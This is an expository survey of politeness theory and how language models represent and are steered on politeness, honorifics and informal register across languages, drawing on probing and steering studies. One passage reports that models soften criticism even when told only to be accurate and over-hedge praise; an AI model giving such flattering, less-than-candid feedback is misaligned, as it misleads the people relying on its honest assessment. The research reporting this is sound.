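If the factors simply add, asking a stranger instead of a friend should increase politeness by the same amount whether the favour is small or large. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the factors independently.

*An investigation of compliance gaining as politeness* reports an early experiment in which 155 people rated how likely they would be to use each of 32 tactics based on Brown and Levinson's strategies. Respondents imagined themselves in one of eight scenarios, which combined high and low values of distance, power and the size of the request. Those imagining a close relationship favoured more polite tactics, whereas the formula predicts that politeness increases with distance. Defenders of the theory have replied that closeness combines familiarity and liking. Liking someone may make a speaker more considerate, while familiarity makes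 elaborate wording less necessary.

The psychologists Holtgraves and Yang studied requests with participants in the United States and South Korea. In 1990, participants judged how polite various requests were and what the requests implied about the speaker's relationship to the hearer. In 1992, participants said how they would make requests of different sizes to people with whom they had different relationships. Politeness generally rose with the three factors, but when one was already high, the others made less difference.

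This interaction could arise even if W alone determines politeness, so it is less damaging to the theory than it may seem. Suppose that politeness equals W up to 8 and then stops rising, because a more polite request would sound absurd. Replacing a friend with a stranger adds 3 to W. For a small favour, W might rise from 3 to 6, and politeness would also rise by 3. For a large favour, W might rise from 7 to 10, but politeness would rise only from 7 to 8. Distance would therefore have a smaller effect on politeness when the imposition is large.

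The sum W = D + P + R would have more difficulty explaining a reversal, in which a small favour requires more politeness towards a stranger than towards a friend, but a large favour requires less. R does not affect whether D + P is larger for the stranger or the friend, so if the stranger is owed more politeness for a small favour, they should be owed at least as much as the friend for a large one. This holds for any rule on which politeness rises with W, or rises and then levels off. If an experiment found such a reversal within one culture, no sum of this kind could explain it, however the scores were chosen.

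Holtgraves and Yang also found in 1992 that Koreans adjusted their politeness to the other person's status more than Americans did. The formula can fit this result if each culture gives the factors its own weights. The manager in the earlier table has a W of 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 if power counts once, and 3 + 8 + 1 = 12 if it counts twice. The vector used to read W must then have a dot product with p of 1 for a culture that counts power once and 2 for a culture that counts it twice. The same fixed vector could work for both cultures only if earlier layers had already scaled the power score for each culture.

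Many critics go further than proposing different weights. Lim reports in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that the largest group of them reject the claim that the theory is universal. Some of the best-known objections are based on Japanese and Chinese, where convention often leaves a speaker little strategic choice.

### Trading honesty against kindness

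Brown and Levinson's formula determines how careful a speaker should be, but not which sentence to choose. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) built a mathematical model of that choice in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*. In their standard example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann's opinion is a score from zero to three hearts. If she thinks the poem deserves none, no answer is both fully honest, like "It was terrible", and fully kind, like "It was amazing".

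In the model, Ann gives each possible utterance w a utility, which depends on her true opinion s:

U(w) = ω_inf · U_inf(w; s) + ω_soc · U_soc(w) + ω_pres · U_pres(w; φ) − C(w)

The weights ω represent how much Ann cares about each of three goals, and C is the penalty for extra words. The informational utility U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that Bob will guess her true opinion after hearing w. The social utility U_soc is the number of hearts that Bob will expect, on average, after hearing it. Bob knows that people are sometimes less honest in order to be kind, so he also infers from her words how she balances honesty and kindness. U_pres is the logarithm of the probability that he infers the balance φ that she wants to project. Ann chooses each utterance with probability proportional to exp(αU), so she usually picks the one with the highest utility, and a larger α makes her do so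 more often.

An invented example shows why the third term matters. Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts and Ann wants to seem both kind and honest. The last two columns ignore the penalty for extra words. One weights information and kindness equally and omits the third term, and the other uses the weights that Yoon and colleagues estimated for people pursuing both goals (0.36, 0.11 and 0.54).

| Utterance | Bob guesses zero hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Bob infers the intended balance | Utility, two goals | Utility, three goals |
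|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −1.30 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.81 |
| "It was amazing" | 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.1 | −0.17 | −2.03 |

With two goals, the blunt answer scores highest by a small margin, but with three, "It wasn't terrible" scores highest by a large one. The vague answer is the best evidence that Ann cares about both honesty and kindness, because a speaker who cared only about honesty would have said "terrible" and one who cared only about kindness would have said "amazing".

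Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenarios, one for each combination of four opinions of a performance and three goals: to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. For each scenario, they chose "It was" or "It wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Participants used more negation about bad performances when they had both goals than when they had only one, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data.

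The full model accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in people's choices, only slightly more than the 96 per cent for a version without the kindness term. A comparison that penalizes extra flexibility favoured the full model much more clearly, by a factor of at least 50,000 over the next best. The full model was also the only version to reproduce the strong preference for answers such as "It wasn't terrible" about the worst performances. However, participants could choose from only eight answers, and all the scenarios were about feedback, so the result may not carry over to requests.

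Like W, the utility is a weighted sum, but the context enters it differently. In W, the facts of the context are themselves the things added. In Yoon and colleagues' model, the speaker's goals set the weights, and each weight multiplies a property of the words. For any two utterances and a given opinion, the difference in utility is

ω_inf · ΔU_inf + ω_soc · ΔU_soc + ω_pres · ΔU_pres − ΔC

If a model's activation represented the three weights along separate directions, one fixed vector could determine whether the model says "terrible" or "not terrible" about a poem worth zero hearts. A different pair of phrases, or a better poem, would require a different vector. A single vector would work for all cases only if earlier layers had already multiplied the weights by the utilities.

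The model is also incomplete for the sister and the manager, because Yoon and colleagues estimated the weights separately for each goal and did not try to explain how a social situation determines them. Brown and Levinson's factors might help explain the weights, for instance if speakers care more about how they come across to someone with power over them.

Speakers also follow habit, and *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* adds a term for what the community usually says. In this model, a polite utterance depends on a weighted mix of what works for the speaker and what others would expect. An experiment with an artificial language separated the two by making the more rewarding form differ from the more frequent one.

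### Hedged praise from language models

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave language models the same task as Yoon and colleagues' participants. Larger models matched people much more closely. Across scenarios, GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, and Llama-3.1-8B's at only 0.11. The best open models also said "wasn't terrible" about a terrible performance when asked to be both kind and informative. But where people's answers varied, a model usually gave the same one every time, and models sometimes softened their criticism even when the goal was only to be accurate.

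Zhao and Hawkins then removed the list of answers and had 156 people write their own replies to the scenarios. They also collected replies from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, and asked another 156 people to compare them. The judges preferred the models' replies 66 per cent of the time. They also recognized that the models had adapted to the goal. For model replies, they preferred one written for the stated goal to one written for a different goal in about 75 per cent of comparisons, against 66 per cent for human replies.

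People and models worded their replies differently, in a way that the preferences do not show. Newer language models labelled the politeness strategies in each reply, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. Both people and models used more positive politeness when the performance they were judging was better. People also used less negative politeness, but the models kept hedging. In an example from the conference version, Zhao and Hawkins's *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, a speaker wants to give accurate feedback on a poem worth two hearts out of three. One person wrote, "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good." A model wrote that it liked most of the poem but that there was "definitely room for improvement in a few places".

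Praise hardly threatens positive face, so Brown and Levinson's theory gives little reason for so much distance. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that training models to avoid harm has also taught them to avoid imposing on people. They warn that a listener may take hedged praise as faint praise. Their judges evidently did not mind the hedging, although some may have picked the nicer-sounding reply without considering how good the performance was supposed to be.

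A fixed steering vector might not correct this seemingly general bias, because the gap between models and people varies and is most noticeable for good performances. A vector strong enough to remove the hedges from praise might also remove them from criticism, where people use them too. Because the models hedge where people are warm, the vector would have to change the kind of politeness as well as the amount. The three models all date from 2024, so newer ones may have a different bias or none.

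### Judging the same words in two contexts

*Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) tests whether models judge a speaker's wording differently in different contexts. It uses an experiment by Solt and colleagues in which 371 people read short dialogues and rated the speaker on qualities such as competence and likeability. In one dialogue, the speaker says that a bicycle cost either "$500" or "about $500", and the hearer is either an insurance agent handling a claim or a friend casually thinking of buying a bicycle.

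Precise speakers seemed more competent overall, but the advantage was larger with the insurance agent. The experiment found five such interactions between wording and context. Precision had no significant overall effect on likeability, but its effect depended on the context, so averaging over the two contexts would have missed it.

GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the direction of all five interactions right but were less accurate about their size. Mühlenbernd divided each model's effect by the human effect, so a perfect match would be 1. When the models received the same instructions as people, the ratios differed from 1 by an average of 0.23 for Claude, 0.46 for GPT and 1.57 for Gemini, whose effects were often two or three times as large as the human ones. Asking the models to consider what the speaker might know and want reduced Gemini's average error to 0.67 and reduced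 the other two models' errors by less.

Language models can therefore combine wording with context when asked for a judgement, though the experiment doesn't show whether they do so when writing their own replies. It suggests that researchers should measure the size of a vector's effect in each context, since a model can correctly identify the better of two remarks but badly misestimate how much better it is.

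### Recognizing familiarity and power

A model can apply W only if it can work out D, P and R, which people seldom state. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Shape of Power*, tested how well models infer relationships from dialogue. They used 38 scenes from French films and 62 from Egyptian ones, and two native speakers independently labelled each scene. The labels included how familiar the characters were with each other, which of them had more power, and how their social status differed. The models received the dialogue with summaries of the scene and the story so far.

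The scores below measure agreement, corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The last column gives the agreement between the human annotators.

| Judgement | Films | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | French | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Familiarity | Egyptian | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Power difference | French | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Power difference | Egyptian | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
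| Status difference | French | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Status difference | Egyptian | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

Both models judged familiarity nearly as well as people did, but both judged power badly. Their results for status varied more. Gemini came fairly close to human agreement on the Egyptian films, whereas GPT-5.1 did barely better than chance on the French ones.

Some of the difficulty lies in the question itself, since the annotators agreed much less about power than about familiarity. In a film about an abusive father, one annotator saw a parent's authority and the other saw coercion. In such cases the models tended to choose legitimate authority, often applying that label to coercion or the use of rewards. With only two annotators per scene, it's hard to tell how much of a low score comes from a model's mistakes and how much comes from questions on which many people would disagree.

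These results suggest that a weightiness direction would capture distance more easily than power. An error in power changes W by the same amount, so if a model scores the manager's power as 2 instead of 4, W falls from 8 to 6. That is one point below the stranger's 7, and the model will be more casual with the manager than with the stranger. A prompt that says "my manager" makes this mistake less likely because it names the role. The films are closer to conversations in which the model has to infer who has power over whom from what people say.

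## Honorifics and in-group speech

Brown and Levinson's formula measures how far an act threatens someone's face, but Japanese speakers also adjust their politeness when no one's face is threatened. The same fact can take a different sentence ending depending on the listener. "Today is Saturday" might be *kyō wa doyōbi da* to a close friend, *kyō wa doyōbi desu* to an acquaintance and *kyō wa doyōbi de gozaimasu* to a valued customer.

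### Politeness as convention

Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, used such sentences to argue that Brown and Levinson's idea of face does not fit Japanese. In her view, Japanese speakers care less about freedom from interference than about their position relative to others in a group. Her other main example was *yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which people say when they first meet. The phrase is polite even though it literally asks the listener to treat the speaker well, which Matsumoto considered an imposition.

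In 1989 the linguist Sachiko Ide drew a more general distinction between volition and discernment, or *wakimae*. Volition covers strategies such as jokes, hedges and apologies, which speakers choose to achieve something. Discernment means choosing the form that convention requires for a relationship, with little room for strategy. In *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, Pizziconi recounts Ide's view that discernment plays a larger part in languages with more elaborate systems of formality, so it matters more in Japanese than in American English. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide later traced discernment to the large number of Japanese expressions that signal a speaker's attitude to the context, and to a sense of self divided between an in-group (*uchi*) and an out-group (*soto*).

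Gu Yueguo raised a similar objection for Chinese in 1990. He proposed a separate politeness principle, with its own maxims, in response to Brown and Levinson's claim that their theory is universal (Zhou and Zhang, 2018). One maxim requires speakers to lower themselves and raise others, which they can do even when a remark threatens nobody.

Defenders of Brown and Levinson reply that the formula already explains the three versions of "Today is Saturday." The linguist Mayumi Usami pointed out that weightiness rises when the listener is a superior. Pizziconi, who defends much of Brown and Levinson's theory, finds this reply incomplete because it doesn't explain why the sentence should threaten anyone's face. This gap is serious for the theory but matters less for a direction in a language model. Even if the imposition is zero, the sum of distance and power rises from the friend to the acquaintance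 to the customer, which is the right order. A vector that encoded this sum could predict the ending whether or not the speaker was protecting anyone's face.

Pizziconi also disputes Matsumoto's reading of *yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, arguing that its humble construction normally describes actions that benefit the listener, and that the phrase treats the listener as someone important enough to grant favours. Pizziconi therefore interprets it as positive politeness, which Brown and Levinson's theory allows for. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, disagrees, arguing that the phrase acknowledges the listener's place in relation to the speaker.

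Haugh cites the linguist Shigeko Okamoto's finding that Japanese speakers often depart from the norms for honorifics. For example, two strangers may start out with polite endings, and then one of them makes a joke in a more casual style, briefly treating the other as a member of the same group. This complicates any search for a direction, because a probe needs labels and some contexts allow more than one correct form.

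### Respectful, humble and polite forms

Japanese verbs can express the speaker's relationship to the listener and to the person the sentence is about. Pizziconi's *Honorifics* sets out the usual classification. Polite forms, such as the verb ending *-masu*, show deference to the listener. Respectful forms show deference to the person who performs the action. Humble forms describe an action by the speaker or someone in the speaker's group, and lower that person to raise somebody else.

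| Verb | Neutral | Respectful | Humble |
|---|---|---|---|
| do | *suru* | *nasaru* | *itasu* |
| eat | *taberu* | *meshiagaru* | *itadaku* |
| go | *iku* | *irassharu* | *mairu* |

In Japanese, an employee telling a colleague that their manager is going to Osaka might use the respectful verb *irasshaimasu*, with its polite ending directed at the colleague. When she tells a client the same thing, she uses the humble verb *mairimasu*, even though the manager has just as much power over her. Haugh explains a similar case, in which a secretary takes a call for his boss from outside the company. The secretary speaks for the whole company, so being modest about his own group includes being modest about his boss.

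Both verbs end in *-masu*, so the employee is polite to both listeners, but her deference to the manager reverses. To represent this, a model needs at least two numbers, one for politeness to the listener and one for deference to the manager, and the second has to depend on who is listening.

Haugh also gives an example in which speaking to an outsider calls for more deference toward the person mentioned. Students often leave the polite suffix *-san* off a close friend's name when they talk to the friend, but they have to add it when they talk to the friend's parents, because the friend then counts as part of the parents' group. A weighted sum that always subtracts deference for an outside listener could therefore handle the manager but not the friend.

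| Person mentioned | Listener | Deference to the person mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Own manager | Colleague | High |
| Own manager | Client | Low |
| Close friend | The friend | Low |
| Close friend | The friend's parents | High |

A weighted sum cannot both lower deference to the manager and raise deference to the friend, because an outside listener would change the total by the same amount in both cases. The sum leaves out whether the person mentioned belongs to the listener's group, which depends on both people. Some layer of the model must compute this before a fixed vector can identify the right form.

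Judging a form that someone has already used takes one more step, which is matching the form to the addressee. *Irasshaimasu* is right with the colleague and wrong with the client, and *mairimasu* is the reverse. Blunt and deferential requests to intimate and distant addressees follow the same pattern.

A detector could identify every respectful form and still be wrong about whether the speaker is being respectful. Pizziconi notes that Japanese linguists have long listed irony and contempt among the uses of honorifics, and she argues that listeners infer from context whether the speaker means deference.

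### Probing a small Japanese model

In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Florian Braun (2026) looked for several of these distinctions inside TinySwallow-1.5B, a 28-layer Japanese model from Sakana AI and the Institute of Science Tokyo. Braun wrote 56 test items for each of four features. Each item has two versions of a scenario and two possible continuations.

The honorific items vary the relationship between speaker and listener, for instance by making the listener a client's senior manager. The implicit-subject items leave out the subject, as Japanese often does, so the model has to work out who is meant. The in-group items use pairs of verbs such as *ageru* and *kureru*. Both mean "give", but *kureru* is for gifts to the speaker or the speaker's group. The refusal items contrast a direct no with a hint such as *chotto…* ("it's a little…").

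Braun trained linear probes on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt to detect which version of the scenario the prompt contained. The probes were trained on 70 per cent of the prompts and tested on the rest, using five different splits. In a separate test, Braun compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two continuations in each version, and counted how often the more probable continuation changed with the scenario.

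Comparing continuations of different lengths requires a correction, because each extra token lowers the total probability. Suppose an indirect refusal has 12 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and a direct one has 4 tokens with an average of −2.5. The totals are −24 and −10, so the direct refusal scores higher even though its tokens are less probable on average. Braun therefore divided each total log-probability by the number of tokens.

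The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer, where guessing would score 0.5. The third column shows how well a random direction did on the same task.

| Feature | Probe | Random direction | Preference flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorific register | 0.96 | 0.64 | 93% |
| Implicit subject | 0.48 | 0.52 | 77% |
| In-group reference | 0.38 | 0.54 | 79% |
| Indirect refusal | 0.95 | 0.57 | 43% |

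Honorific register is the most promising case for a fixed direction. The difference of means scored 0.95, almost as high as the trained probe. However, the two versions of a scenario have to describe different relationships, so the probe may only detect that the prompt mentions a senior manager, rather than which verb form the relationship requires. A stricter test would mention the same people in both versions and swap only their roles, as in telling a manager about a friend and telling a friend about a manager.

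The results on indirect refusal show that this worry is realistic. The probe scored 0.95, yet the model's preference flipped in fewer than half of the items. Braun blames the items, because the indirect refusals were much longer than the direct ones and the two versions of the prompt also differed in unintended ways. Those unintended differences can explain the probe's success, but length cannot, because the probe is applied at the last token of the prompt, before the model has processed either continuation. Length did distort the comparison of continuations, and once Braun corrected for it, the model barely preferred one to the other. With such small margins, almost any change to the prompt could flip the preference about half the time.

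The probes found nothing for implicit subjects and in-group reference, but the model's preferences usually changed with the scenario, so the information must have been somewhere in the model. It may have stayed at earlier tokens, such as the words that describe the people, where the model can still use it when processing later tokens. It may have been at the last token in a form that a linear probe can't read. Or the model may have combined the facts only while processing the continuation, which is Braun's explanation. The last token of the prompt has to determine only the next token, and Japanese verbs come at the end of the sentence, so the choice between *ageru* and *kureru* may not arise until several tokens later. Braun also trained probes at the end of the continuation, but they reached only 0.61 for implicit subjects and 0.52 for in-group reference. A random direction scored 0.59 on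 the in-group task.

The probe's 0.38 for in-group reference is oddly low for the best of 28 layers, possibly because the prompts form nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. If one member of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that relies on overall similarity will get the test prompt wrong. This could hide a weak signal, so the low scores are not good evidence that the information was absent.

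A high flip rate doesn't show that the model chose the right form, because a model that was humble to juniors and casual with superiors would also flip every time. Braun also reports how often the model preferred the correct continuation. For the honorific items, this was 55 per cent in one version of the scenario and 34 per cent in the other. These percentages are incompatible with the reported flip rate of 93 per cent. If the correct form changes with the scenario, a model that flips is either right both times or wrong both times, so the percentages can differ by at most 7 points, but they differ by 21. If the same form is correct in both versions, each flip makes the model right exactly once, so the percentages must add up to at least 93, but they add up to 89. Braun may not have corrected these percentages for length. Until someone recalculates them, the flip rates suggest that the model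 is sensitive to context but not that it follows the norms.

The study also covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Each split had only about 34 test prompts, so a single prompt changed a probe's score by three points. Braun wrote the items alone and plans to have native speakers annotate a larger set independently. None of the in-group items tests the choice between respectful and humble verbs for one's own manager.

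Braun proposes using the difference of means as a steering vector but ran no steering experiments. The argument that it would work relies on the vector's accuracy as a classifier, but in *AxBench* good detectors often steered poorly.

### Two polite levels in Korean

Korean verb endings traditionally distinguish six speech levels, three of which are common today. *Hapsyo* is formal and polite, *haeyo* is polite but less formal, and *hae* is casual, used with family and close friends. In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) told 11 models to act as in-car assistants and assigned one of these three levels for each reply. On average, the models used the assigned level in 87 per cent of cases for *hae*, 66 per cent for *hapsyo* and 55 per cent for *haeyo*. They often confused the two polite levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with at least 82 per cent at every level, while Llama-3.3-70B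 used *haeyo* in only 20 per cent of the cases that required it.

A reply failed if even one sentence was at the wrong level, so a model that gets each sentence right 90 per cent of the time would pass only about 66 per cent of four-sentence replies. But language models also had trouble recognizing the levels. When Jeong and colleagues used models to grade the replies, the grades agreed with human judgements 69 per cent of the time. Adding a simple check of the sentence endings raised this to 94 per cent. People also found *hapsyo* harder to label consistently than *hae*.

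The experiment tested control of form, not appropriateness, because the models did not have to choose which level suited the driver. It does show that a contrast between polite and casual text is too coarse for Korean. A direction computed from that contrast could separate *hae* perfectly from the other two levels but fail to distinguish *haeyo* from *hapsyo*. Adding it to a casual reply might then produce a mixture of *haeyo* and *hapsyo*.

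### Absent people in Hindi and Bengali

Hindi and Bengali speakers must also choose between an honorific and a plain form when they talk about someone who is not there, as in "She is a doctor". Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, studied the introductions to more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language, almost all of them about people. GPT-4o labelled the forms and the subjects' characteristics. On a sample, its labels for the forms matched native speakers' labels 93 per cent of the time in Hindi and 85 per cent in Bengali.

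Honorifics appeared in 78 per cent of the Hindi articles and 87 per cent of the Bengali ones. Writers used them more for famous people and less for children, foreigners and people with a bad reputation. They also used them more for men than for women. In Hindi, 82 per cent of men and 68 per cent of women received honorifics, compared with 88 per cent of men and 85 per cent of women in Bengali.

A direction computed from such text would reflect these patterns. Women are the subjects of about 24 per cent of the Hindi articles that use honorifics and 40 per cent of those that don't. The difference of means between the two groups would therefore point partly from women towards men, and using it to make a model more respectful might also make the model's text more masculine. Balancing the examples by gender would help, but deciding what else to balance requires judging which differences belong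 to the norm. For example, the norm may include withholding honorifics from a war criminal, but many Hindi speakers may reject withholding them from women as a bias.

Mukherjee and colleagues then asked six language models to write about people with the same characteristics. The models either wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali or wrote in English and translated their own text. The table shows how often GPT-4o used honorifics.

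| Task | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about a named person | 61% | 85% |
| Writing about an invented person | 81% | 89% |
| Translating a text about a named person | 56% | 49% |
| Translating a text about an invented person | 61% | 48% |

In Bengali, translation cut the use of honorifics by more than a third, though the people described had the same characteristics. To match Wikipedia, GPT-4o would need to change its use of honorifics by about 2 percentage points when writing about named people and 38 when translating. A vector at a fixed strength is unlikely to produce both changes. Other models had different biases. When writing about named people in Bengali, Llama-3.1 used honorifics almost every time and Gemma only 27 per cent of the time.

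Translation from English is hard partly because the original often doesn't show the relationships between the people involved. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace e-mails into Japanese. They compared a plain request to translate with prompts that identified the recipient as a Japanese colleague, with or without an explanation of Japanese business norms, and 50 native speakers rated the tone. Tenzer and colleagues conclude that the more specific prompts can make the translations fit Japanese norms better. Unlike a prompt, a fixed vector that strengthens honorifics cannot specify whether the recipient is a colleague, a manager or a client.

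## Informal register across languages

Honorifics depend on the grammar of particular languages, but casual speech is far more widespread. If one vector made a model more casual in Russian, Thai and Amharic, it would be the best candidate so far for a fixed social direction. A 2026 experiment found something close to this.

Register is the variety of language that people use for a particular kind of situation. The same person might write "I regret that I am unable to attend" to a committee and "can't make it, sorry" to a friend. Researchers often reduce register to a level of formality, and slang is one of the clearest signs of an informal register.

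### One word with two senses

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for informal register inside Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's 9-billion-parameter model. Just comparing slang with standard text could have misled them. "Dude" rarely occurs in formal writing, so a feature that detects only that word would look like a feature for informality.

They therefore chose words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and in "That movie was straight fire." The word is the same, so any difference between the activations at "fire" has to come from the words before it. The data set contains 8,621 examples from sources such as subtitles, song lyrics and social media, and covers 130 words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian. GPT-4o-mini labelled the unlabelled examples, and at least 92 per cent of its slang labels were correct.

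### Features shared by three languages

Google had already published sparse autoencoders that decompose Gemma's activations into 131,072 features per layer. For each feature i, Kialy and colleagues computed how much more often it was active on the chosen words when they were slang:

Δᵢ = P(feature i active | slang) − P(feature i active | literal)

In English, for example, feature 93521 at layer 20 was active on 40.7 per cent of slang tokens and 1.0 per cent of literal ones, a difference (Δ) of 0.397. Kialy and colleagues listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each of the three languages, then counted how many lists each feature appeared in.

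| Lists containing the feature | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 | 10 |
| Exactly two | 32 | 30 |
| Only one | 209 | 210 |

Most of the features are therefore specific to one language. Chance alone could produce some overlap, because some features are active much more often than others and so are more likely to get a high Δ in every language. Three random lists of 100 would almost never share a feature, so they would understate this overlap. To account for it, Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and repeated the whole procedure. The shuffled lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than 7.

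The shuffling doesn't rule out that some shared features detect a word's meaning instead of its register. Suppose one word has 90 slang examples and 10 literal ones, and a second word has the reverse. A feature that is active only on the first word then has a Δ of 0.8. Words for "bomb" are among the five most frequent slang terms in both Hebrew and Russian, so a feature for bombs might appear on both languages' lists. Detecting a single word's meaning can't explain the best shared features, however. The five most frequent English words account for only 23 per cent of the slang examples, but feature 93521 was active on 41 per cent of the slang tokens, so it must respond to many different words. It also raises the probability of tokens such as "vibes", "swag" and "dope". About half of the shared features promote informal words like these, most of them English, and Kialy and colleagues accept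 that the representation may be partly anchored in English.

They also report that the shared features form a cluster. At layer 20, the average cosine between two shared features is 0.152, about 7.8 times the typical size of the cosine between a shared feature and a random one. At layer 9, the ratio is 4.3. The cluster is loose, though, because a cosine of 0.152 corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees, close to perpendicular.

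This matters because the steering vector is the average of the ten features, rescaled to length 1. If n vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of c, their average cosine with this vector is

√[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

For n = 10 and c = 0.152, the cosine is 0.49, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. If the ten directions were perpendicular, the angle would be 72 degrees. The single informality direction is therefore a compromise between ten rather different directions.

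### Steering formality in nine languages

Kialy and colleagues added multiples of this vector at layer 20 while Gemma completed 20 sentence openings, such as "The exam results were", in nine languages. Positive multiples should make the text more casual and negative ones more formal. GPT-4o-mini scored each completion's formality from 0 to 1. In four of the languages, one fluent speaker also rated 30 completions. The last column gives the correlation between these ratings and GPT-4o-mini's scores.

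| Language | Used to find the features | Steering strength and formality | GPT-4o-mini and human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.40 | 0.47 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.51 | 0.37 |
| German | No | −0.46 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | No | −0.51 | Not checked |
| Hindi | No | −0.43 | Not checked |
| Thai | No | −0.50 | Not checked |
| Georgian | No | −0.33 | Not checked |
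| Amharic | No | −0.44 | Not checked |

The vector worked about as well in the six new languages as in the original three. But German is the only new language in which a person checked the formality scores, so the evidence for Thai or Amharic depends on GPT-4o-mini's scores alone. About 10 per cent of the completions switched language, mostly to English, and did so more often when the vector pushed towards informality. The rest were not just translated English slang; one Russian completion, for example, called the film a *bomba*.

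A correlation doesn't measure how large the effect is, because its value varies with the strengths the researchers test. The average formality scores from a separate test in two languages are more informative.

| Language | Strength −150 | No steering | Strength 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| German | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Vectors made from ten random features left the averages between 0.42 and 0.49, so the effect is specific to the chosen features. The effect is also weaker towards formality. In German, the vector lowered the score by 0.28 when steering towards informality but raised it by only 0.17 when steering towards formality. One likely reason is that the features were selected for being active on slang, and text without slang is not necessarily formal. For example, "The food was nice" contains no slang but would be out of place in a legal opinion. The test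 probably overstates the usable effect towards informality, since Gemma's text became much less fluent at strengths above 100.

Other vectors also controlled informality. For each of the three original languages, Kialy and colleagues built a vector from features that ranked among the top 20 for slang in the other two languages but not in that one. At layer 20, these vectors had correlations of −0.72 to −0.77 with formality, stronger than those of the ten shared features. The layer 9 features also steered more strongly than the layer 20 features, although they are less tightly clustered. The experiment is good evidence that these vectors can control form, but it gives little reason to think that the model stores informality in any one of them, since several different vectors have the same effect.

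### How readers perceive steered text

GPT-4o-mini scored only formality, so its scores could not show other changes in the text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked 190 people to rate several qualities of text steered for emotional tone rather than formality. Each vector was the difference between the mean activations for Reddit comments expressing one emotion and those for comments expressing the others, and they added it at every layer of a Llama 3 model. Readers rated the intensity of six emotions from 0 to 7.

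| Target emotion | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed the intended change for every emotion except surprise. But the text became harder to understand above a steering strength of about 0.15 to 0.2, and the last column is for 0.35. The vectors also changed untargeted emotions. Readers found more sadness in text steered towards fear and more anger in text steered towards disgust, while an automatic classifier mostly detected only the target emotion.

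The informality vector could have similar side effects. Its two strongest features favour words such as "awesome" and "badass", so it may make text more enthusiastic as well as more casual. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the slang and literal uses of a word can differ in emotion and social stance, and doubt that register can be fully separated from meaning.

### Casual speech and insults between friends

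The vector changes how formal a sentence is, whether or not the change suits the context. One of the test openings was "Yo, that party was", which invites a casual ending. Steering towards informality produced "LIT last night!", and steering towards formality produced "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people". A friend might find the second ending rather stiff, but the formality score doesn't measure that.

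People's preferences about chatbots also depend on the situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews a study by Cox and Ooi in which people judged screenshots of conversations and found a formal chatbot more appropriate than a casual one only when the chatbot asked for medical history. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a study of chatbots that use the slang of minority groups, one participant didn't object to queer slang but thought there was "a time and a place to use it". Another felt the chatbot was mocking LGBT people.

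Insults between friends are harder still. *Towards an anatomy of impoliteness* (Culpeper, 1996) distinguishes inherent impoliteness, which is rude in any context, from mock impoliteness, which is rude only on the surface. Geoffrey Leech had already described a Banter Principle, which Peter Trudgill explains in a newspaper column. Good friends don't need to be polite to each other, so a joking insult can show how close they are. Trudgill gives the example of saying to someone who has just worked for 16 hours: "Been taking things a bit easy today then, have you?" From a friend this is sympathy, but an exhausted employee might not take it that way from a manager. Irony uses polite words to express something impolite, as when someone says "Oh, thank you very much!" to a person who has broken their favourite vase.

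A direction for inherent impoliteness could in principle work in every context, but a direction for mock impoliteness has to combine information about the words and the relationship between the speakers. A direction that measures only informality would not distinguish mock impoliteness from a real insult. The Greek phrase *re malaka*, for example, can mean something like "dude" or be a crude insult. Both uses are informal, so both would have a high projection on that direction.

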